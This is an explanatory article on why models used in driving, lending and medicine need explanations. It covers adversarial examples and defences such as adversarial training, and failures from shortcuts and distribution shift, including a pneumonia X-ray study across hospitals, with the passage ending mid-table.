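# Why AI systems in self-driving cars, banking and healthcare need to explain their predictions, and how brittle machine-learning models are

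## Background: models in cars, banks and hospitals that cannot say why

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to give people usable explanations of why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. Interest in these explanations is greatest where a wrong prediction can injure someone or cost them money, and the standard examples are self-driving cars, lending and medicine. Much of that interest comes from what researchers call brittleness, which means that models tend to fail after a change in the input or setting that should not matter. For example, a model can label thousands of test images almost without error and then mislabel one that looks to a person just like the others.

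### What a trained model is

A model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a prediction. Burkart and Huber (2020) write it as h(x) = y in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*. The input x is a list of numbers that describes one case, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or an applicant's income and debts. The prediction y is either a label or a quantity, such as a steering angle. For yes-or-no questions, the model usually outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and a person decides in advance how high the score must be to count as a yes.

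To fit the function, engineers collect n examples with known answers and run a learning algorithm that looks for the h with the smallest average error,

(1/n) · Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where S measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer, for instance as the square of the difference. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, has a fixed form and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training nudges the weights, over and over, in the direction that lowers the average error. Reasons play no part in this. Any function with a low average error will do, whatever cue in the data it relies on.

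A low error on the training examples proves little, because a model can memorise them. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the held-back examples. The proportion it gets right is the test accuracy, and the proportion it gets wrong is the test error. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a small network that made no errors on the handwritten digits it was trained on and got 1.64% of the test digits wrong. A much simpler linear model got 6.7% of the training digits and 7.4% of the test digits wrong. The network is plainly better at reading digits from that collection, but nobody can infer from its test error which digits it will misread next, or how well it would read digits from somewhere else.

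Why engineers cannot just look inside and find out is easiest to see in a toy case. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, start from a formula that predicts rent from the area of a flat, x₁, and its number of bedrooms, x₂:

y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500.

Anyone can read this: more area, more rent. Then they put a layer of two intermediate values between input and output:

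z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232

z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500

y′ = 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125.

Multiplying out gives y′ = 28.6 − 0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂, so in this made-up model rent falls as area increases. Few readers will have spotted this from the three lines, and this is the easy case, because the layers collapse into one short formula. A neural network applies a non-linear step between layers, such as setting negative values to zero, which prevents the collapse. It also has thousands or millions of intermediate values, compared with two in the toy model.

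ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). A person doing one operation a second would need more than 300 years to follow one prediction. Such a network is a black box in the sense that its makers cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction, even though they have every weight and can rerun every step.

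Examining a network one unit at a time does not obviously explain its predictions. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the images that most strongly activated a single unit and found that they shared features, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Random mixtures of units produced equally coherent sets of images, so there was no special reason to think that each unit stood for something. Later work has been more promising, and Gilpin and colleagues describe methods that match some single units to recognisable objects or textures. However, labelling some units is still far from explaining a single prediction.

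### A car, a loan and a scan

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a simple neural network to steer a car. They fed it images from a camera behind the windscreen and adjusted its 250,000 weights to reduce the difference between its steering commands and the human driver's. They trained it on about 72 hours of driving. Although they never explicitly trained the network to detect road edges, its first layers learned to respond to road outlines.

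To score the network, the team replayed about 100 miles of recorded routes in a simulator and counted six seconds as non-autonomous each time the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. Ten such lapses in 600 seconds would give a score of 90% autonomy. On a typical real drive, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. At six seconds a lapse, that equals twelve takeovers an hour. The test routes and most of the training footage were from New Jersey, so the simulator score is weak evidence about roads elsewhere.

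Carmakers have since adopted the same design on a far larger scale. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that Tesla's 2024 driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network that turns camera images into control commands. The software's successor repeats this calculation about 36 times a second. Rivian, another carmaker, trains its network to output a path for the car to follow.

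The car itself acts on the output immediately, and at 50 kilometres an hour it travels less than 40 centimetres between one cycle and the next. In the systems that carmakers sell to private drivers, the driver watches the road, stays responsible and has to take over when something goes wrong. A driverless taxi has no such person. Waymo, the most prominent company in that business, runs its service in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An error can injure or kill passengers and other road users. No one can read an explanation in the time the error takes to happen, so a full account can only come afterwards. Burkart and Huber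 point out that the developer, the people in the crash and the courts all want one then.

A lender's model takes entries from a form, such as income, outstanding debt and missed payments, and produces a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender sets a cut-off and refuses applicants who score below it. The model may be a scorecard, which adds up a weight for each entry, or a neural network that no loan officer could work through by hand. Either way, software or an employee acts on the score, often within minutes.

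Wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant, while wrongly approving one mostly harms the lender, although a borrower who cannot repay suffers too. A bad loan shows up over months or years, but the lender does not find out whether a person it turned away would have repaid, so wrong refusals are largely missing from the data it would use to measure accuracy. In their survey, Burkart and Huber remark that hardly anyone asks why a loan was approved. Applicants do ask why they were refused, and according to the survey, lenders are legally required to be able to answer.

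In a hospital, the model's input is a scan and its prediction is a diagnosis. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a classifier for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The classifier labels an image yes or no, and a method from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare then picks out earlier images to show the radiologist the basis for the label. A doctor can overrule the prediction before treatment, at least in principle. If the mistake gets through, a severe pneumothorax can become an emergency within minutes, while a missed early tumour may harm the patient over months. In a user study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests that a doctor can learn to anticipate a model without getting better at the diagnosis.

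### What counts as an explanation

If a bank refuses a woman a loan and she asks why, it might reply that income and payment history carry the most weight in its model. This general description may be true across all applicants even if something else caused her refusal. An individual explanation gives the reason for this one prediction, for example that two missed payments last spring pulled her score below the cut-off.

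Burkart and Huber make the same distinction formally. Their procedure for a general explanation takes the model and a whole dataset as input, while their procedure for an individual explanation takes the model, one case and the prediction for that case. The individual explanation holds only for that case and others very close to it. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise lists a user's understanding of individual decisions and of the overall model as separate things to measure.

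The bank could also disclose its code, its weights or its training data, but that would not answer her question. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a network's makers can always give a complete account of it by revealing every operation and parameter, but that it is hard to give a complete account that people can also understand. For example, the Autoware Foundation released the trained weights of *AutoE2E* (2026), an open research model for driving with about 79.9 million weights, together with the code for training and evaluation. Someone who downloads all of it can usefully test the model on scenes of their own choosing, but cannot tell from the files why it would bear left at a given junction.

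Interpretability is also different from explainability. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Burkart and Huber cite a demanding test, that someone could take the input and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A ten-line scorecard passes, but ResNet fails because the calculation for a single image would take a person three centuries. Explainability is a looser requirement, which a black box can meet if some method gives an understandable account of its predictions. That method is usually a second procedure that engineers run afterwards.

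The difference matters because a black box's explanation is produced separately from its prediction and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually did. A scorecard's explanation is the calculation itself. Researchers don't use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" consistently, though. Gilpin and colleagues call a description interpretable when people can understand it, and for explainability they also require the account to be complete enough to audit.

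### Where the demand came from

The conclusions of early AI programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the hand-written rules it had used to reach a diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits van Lent and colleagues with the first use of the abbreviation XAI, in 2004. It became common only after learned models had replaced hand-written rules.

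One of the main reasons to want explanations came in December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called such images adversarial examples. Their abstract also describes the solutions that networks learn as "uninterpretable", so the paper reported both that the models break easily and that people cannot interpret them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on simpler machine-learning models to well before 2013, but the 2013 result concerned the networks that were then setting records in image recognition.

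In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on personal data that some scholars read as containing a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Burkart and Huber say only that it "could require" one. In the same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals for an explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, its first manager, summed up its purpose in questions a user would want to ask a black box, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?". He listed transport, medicine and finance among the fields where such answers were needed.

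Druce and colleagues, one of the teams in the programme, discovered that an agent was brittle while trying to explain its actions. They had trained it to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies, and it played about as well as a person. They wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on", but their method produced nothing sensible. After much debugging they began to suspect the agent, so they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other spots. The score plummeted each time. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule, a fault that its earlier scores had hidden. The team concluded that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable".

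The programme's user studies, with about 12,700 participants, were more encouraging. Turek reports that explanations helped people most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, although the effort of interpreting them could also hinder people. In 2021, Druce and colleagues still wrote that opacity kept such models out of critical uses in nearly all cases. Tesla's single-network software reached the road in 2024, so in driving, at least, the demand for explanations now applies to cars already in use.

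A model with high test accuracy can still fail on an input that looks ordinary to a person, and nobody can tell in advance from its accuracy or weights which input that will be. People who act on its predictions, or are harmed by them, therefore need explanations of individual predictions so that they can catch a failure, contest it or repair the model.

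## Adversarial examples: small changes that flip a prediction

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate a change to a correctly classified image, often too slight to see, that makes the model misclassify it. The altered image is an adversarial example.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be a model, x an input that it classifies correctly, and y the true label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

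‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

while the true label of x + δ is still y. Here δ lists the changes, one number per pixel value, ‖δ‖ measures their overall size, and ε is a budget that the researcher fixes in advance. A computer can check the two formulas. Only a person can check that the label still fits, so researchers usually pick a small ε and assume that it does.

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. They succeeded for every image and every network they tried. In one set of photographs, changes averaging about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1 made a network label every picture "ostrich".

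A looser definition, quoted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", no matter how large the change. That would include a bright sticker on an object. But measuring robustness requires a limit on the size of the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey, which would defeat any classifier.

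Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₀ norm counts how many numbers changed. An attack that is strong under one measure may be weak under another, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced a separate attack for each.

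Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "ship". Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each number can change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ₂ budget is 0.5, which allows only about 2 steps per number if the change is spread evenly, although an attacker can also concentrate it in a few pixels.

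These norms only roughly measure what people notice. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it can be a large change under all three norms. A change that is small under these norms can also alter what people see in an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people and estimated that about 10% of all images attacked within the 8/255 budget no longer fit their label. These images are not adversarial examples by the definition above, but they still count as the model's mistakes in benchmarks.

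Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate the most damaging change. Anyone can do this to a model with published weights, such as AutoE2E. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the predictions. Some attackers may know only roughly how the engineers designed and trained the model. "Black box" here refers to what the attacker can see, but in the ordinary sense a model can be a black box even to its makers.

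### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker wants a higher score s and may move each input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. Each move then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

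ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, each input contributes only 0.0005. The total depends on how many inputs there are, as the table shows. Its last column gives the typical shift if the attacker picks each direction by coin toss and all weights are the same size, in which case most of the moves cancel out.

| Number of inputs | Shift in the worst direction | Typical shift in a random direction |
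|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.16 |

Many models turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Shifting the score by 0.5 can move a borderline case from 44% to 56%, and shifting it by 50 can move a case from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. It depends on the average weight staying the same as inputs are added, which training does not guarantee. If weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, the shift for 100,000 inputs would be no larger than for 1,000. Still, the effect is easy to produce in practice. The team trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using 784 pixels per image, and it got 1.6% wrong. After they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, it got 99%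 wrong. People could still read the digits easily despite the size of the change, because the pixels in these images are nearly all either ink or blank paper.

Random changes do far less damage than calculated ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the model still got 51% right. It got none right after calculated changes about a sixteenth as large.

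### The fast gradient sign method

In a neural network, no single weight connects a pixel to the score, so the attacker needs a substitute for the weight's sign. The gradient provides one. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the network's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

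δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the error, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. Every pixel changes by exactly ε, becoming brighter if brightening it increases the error and darker if brightening it reduces the error. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. For a two-class linear model, it finds the change that increases the error most when no pixel may change by more than ε. For a network, it only approximates that change, and it works well if the network is almost linear near the image.

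Their best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A person sees the same panda in both. Because the network was more confident in its wrong answer, someone checking its least confident predictions first would have started with the correct one.

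The method also works on images other than the panda. With a budget of 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A later attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and reducing any pixel change that exceeds the budget. It usually causes more errors than a single step.

This kind of white-box attack assumes that the attacker can feed exact numbers to the model. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* notes that the change to the panda is too small to save in an ordinary 8-bit image file. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) describes an altered picture of a cat that a network labelled as a desktop computer until a zoom of 0.2% undid the effect. OpenAI then made images that reliably fooled networks from various distances and angles.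 Researchers have since altered road signs and medical scans, and have attacked the explanations that accompany predictions.

### Why networks can be fooled

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, found near almost every image but so improbable that test sets never contain them. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found that as they moved an image little by little in the gradient-sign direction, the network gave wrong answers over one broad, continuous stretch. This fits a network that is close to linear, where the direction of the change matters much more than the exact point it reaches.

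If near-linearity causes this weakness, models that are far from linear should resist attacks better. The team tried RBF networks, which make confident predictions only for inputs close to particular points. These networks still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the team could not train more powerful versions well. Combining twelve ordinary networks barely helped, as the combined model still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted all twelve.

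Near-linearity explains how small changes build up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks use these patterns because they do predict the label.

They define a feature as any number calculated from an input, such as how furry an image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, meaning that the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up useful features even if they aren't robust or people can't see them.

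To test this, the team built a training set in which only the invisible patterns could help. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new set looks full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

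It got 63.3% of them right. Guessing would have given 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the two networks scored 87.9% and 96.6%.

The alterations might have left faint visible traces of the new class, so the researchers ran a harsher version with a fixed rule for relabelling, for instance that every dog becomes a cat. Visible shapes were then always paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, so it very likely learned something real from the alterations.

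According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published comments on the result, and even those who had been sceptical replicated and largely extended the findings. How to interpret the result is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should help across different ways of training a model, a stricter test than the original one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed from several networks for the same image, and recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog. So people may be able to recognise some of the patterns, even if they look meaningless in a single network.

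Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way, since another researcher had built some that exploit no useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features interfere with each other. The near-linearity and invisible-pattern explanations are compatible with each other, because near-linearity accounts for the size of the effect and invisible patterns account for its direction.

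If the invisible patterns are real, they make a model's predictions harder to explain. Suppose a network calls a picture a cat partly because of a pattern nobody can see. An explanation that cites the ears and whiskers is easy to understand but leaves out part of the cause, while a faithful one would mean nothing to the reader. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They propose changing how the model learns, because a better explanation method cannot remove the patterns.

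### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker without access to a model's weights can train a substitute model, alter an image until the substitute misclassifies it, and try the same image on the real target. This often works, and researchers call it transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each, so the two networks shared no training images. They then altered test digits to fool the first network and showed them to the second. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network every time, the second got only 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the changes were roughly 50% larger, the second network got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

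Separate models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on digits altered to fool the network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The team thinks this happens because models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to patterns that the models share, and tested this by training five network designs on their data relabelled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned most from this data were also the most easily fooled by images made to attack the original network.

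A company that keeps its weights secret therefore gains some protection, but an attacker who can collect similar data may not need them.

### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence is adversarial training. Whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on the images as they are, adversarial training looks for the weights θ with the smallest average error after the worst allowed change to each image:

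min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the error on one image. At each step the computer first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the attacked images right. In their first trials with the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the mistakes that remained, the network was still 81.4% confident on average.

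A network trained against one attack may, however, resist only that attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the permitted changes to an image were large, networks trained on single-step attacks had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. They therefore trained with the stronger attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step white-box attack, and 64.2% when the attacker had to work from a separately trained copy of the network. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

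In principle, a low error under the worst possible change would guarantee that no change within the budget could fool the network. But the computer only searches for the worst change and may miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found no outliers, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the search found the worst change. The protection also doesn't extend much beyond the budget. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those in training.

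Several published defences have failed against better attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests all its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a more effective attack. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, published at a leading computer-vision conference in 2019, scores 0.28%. Mądry and colleagues' approach has withstood attacks much better.

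| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The result in the last row was still the record in April 2026, two years after its publication. Even the best defended network misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images on a task with tiny photographs and only ten classes. With a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench correctly classifies 42.66% of attacked images and 75.22% of unaltered ones.

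More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images. They predict from the trend across smaller networks that robustness will level off near 90%, which is close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images by more than the table suggests. The record network is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network listed there, but other ordinary networks do better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right, and the record network makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on images nobody has tampered with. Some of this gap is due to differences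 in network design. Where Bunzel could compare identical designs, the average loss ranged from 4 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ budget to 14 points on the hundred-class task. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, accuracy falls because adversarial training stops the network from using patterns that help on ordinary images.

All these scores are for image classifiers, so we can't tell from them how well current models that handle both images and text would resist an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that making such models robust may be impractical or even impossible, because nobody has managed it for photographs as simple as those in CIFAR-10. One obstacle is that large models already take a lot of computation to train, and the usual form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 multiplies the computation for each training step by about nine.

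### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness uses a mathematical proof, rather than a search for attacks, to show that no change within the allowed limit can alter the prediction for a given input.

For a linear model, one line of arithmetic can show that no permitted change will flip a prediction. Suppose an applicant scores 3 points above a lender's cut-off, and the permitted changes can shift her score by at most ε · m · n = 0.5. Then none of them can bring her below the cut-off.

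Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of an image classifier could magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. A small bound would have guaranteed that a small change to the image could have only a small effect on the output. This one does not rule out that a change of 0.01 in the image shifts the output by nearly 8,000, though the true effect may be tiny.

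Engineers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this restricts what it can learn. RobustBench lists one such network, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). On CIFAR-10, its provable accuracy within the 8/255 budget is 32.24%, close to the 32.64% it scored under AutoAttack. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. That result is not a record for certified methods, since the leaderboard mainly tracks tested robustness, but it gives an idea of how much this training can reduce accuracy.

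Even a perfect certificate covers only changes within the budget. It also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a network can be certified on a scan where it mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue.

### Why images are more exposed than short tables

A typical image classifier takes in around 150,000 numbers, while a loan application may have 20. With the weights in the worked example, moving all 20 entries by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.01. To shift it by 0.5, the attacker would have to move every entry by half its range. *Adversarial Examples* describes an attack on a network with three inputs. The attack raises the output from 0.27 to 0.82, but it has to move each input by 0.5, a change that would be obvious on a form.

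Each entry in a table also has its own meaning, so a lender can check a stated income against a payslip, whereas nobody checks the brightness of a single pixel. Some entries, such as the number of missed payments, can only change by whole numbers. An applicant also controls only a few of the entries, while someone who can alter an image file can change every pixel.

Even a model with few inputs may put a large weight on one of them, so a small misstatement there can change the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off. A lender that adds thousands of columns, such as a record of every card payment, also loses much of the protection of a short form.

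## Failures on ordinary inputs: shortcuts and shifted data

Models also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". The classifiers had learned to rely on the landscape. A change of background, camera or hospital can be enough to cause this kind of failure.

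### A mark on the scan

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 chest scans, half of them from ill patients. One of its scanners prints a small mark in the corner of each scan, and staff mostly use that scanner for patients who look unwell.

| Hospital A | Scans with the mark | Scans without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A model that ignores the lungs and predicts "ill" whenever it detects the mark gets 475 + 475 = 950 scans right, an accuracy of 95%. In hospital B, the mark appears on half the scans at random. The model therefore classifies half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones correctly, so its accuracy is 50% regardless of how many patients are ill.

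Engineers at hospital A would normally hold back some scans for testing, say 200 chosen at random. About 95 of the 100 ill patients and about 5 of the 100 healthy ones would have the mark, so the model would again score about 95%. Testing on more scans from hospital A would only make that estimate more precise. A model that read the lungs could get the same score, but it might do just as well in hospital B.

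Hospital A could tell the two models apart by testing them on its 50 exceptions, the ill patients without the mark and the healthy patients with it. The mark-reading model gets all 50 wrong, while the lung-reading model would get 47 or 48 right if its errors are unrelated to the mark. But someone has to suspect that the mark matters before they can sort the scans by it, and a test set of 200 scans contains only about ten exceptions.

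Training can even favour the mark over the lungs. Suppose a model can classify only 90% of scans correctly from the lungs, again with errors unrelated to the mark. The two cues then disagree on 14% of scans, and the mark is right in about two thirds of those cases (9.5% of all scans, against 4.5% for the lungs). A model that minimises its average error will therefore follow the mark whenever they disagree.

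### Distribution shift, shortcuts and underspecification

The move from hospital A to hospital B is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound connection with the answer. Either can occur without the other. A model that relies on a shortcut works well as long as the data stay the same, and a new camera that takes blurrier pictures can worsen a model's predictions even if the model has learned no shortcut.

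In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues show that training data may do little to indicate which cue a model should use. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three cues could separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when position no longer matched the shape.

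When several rules fit the data equally well, chance can decide which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that have equal test accuracy but behave differently in use. To check for underspecification, they trained the same model design on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights.

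Researchers trained a ResNet image classifier 50 times. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

The team found the same thing when it trained a model for diabetic eye disease ten times. The copies varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable scores for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed for the new type. Only 287 images came from the new type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the differences.

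Seeds can also affect how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. All 100 matched people's ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some versions associated professions with men or women much more strongly than other versions did. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

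Shortcuts and underspecification need different fixes. If the mark is more predictive than the lungs, every well-trained model will use it, and engineers have to change the data or the training goal. If the two cues are equally predictive, one training run may produce a sound model and the next an unsound one. Engineers then need an extra test, such as one on scans from another hospital, to tell the models apart.

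### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case much like the scanner mark. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

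The AUC measures a model's performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 on the combined test was itself misleading. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It could score higher on the combined test by recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

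The team trained another network only to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also revealed it. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough on its own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

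To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the poor results elsewhere, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They varied the pneumonia rate in each half but kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
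| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

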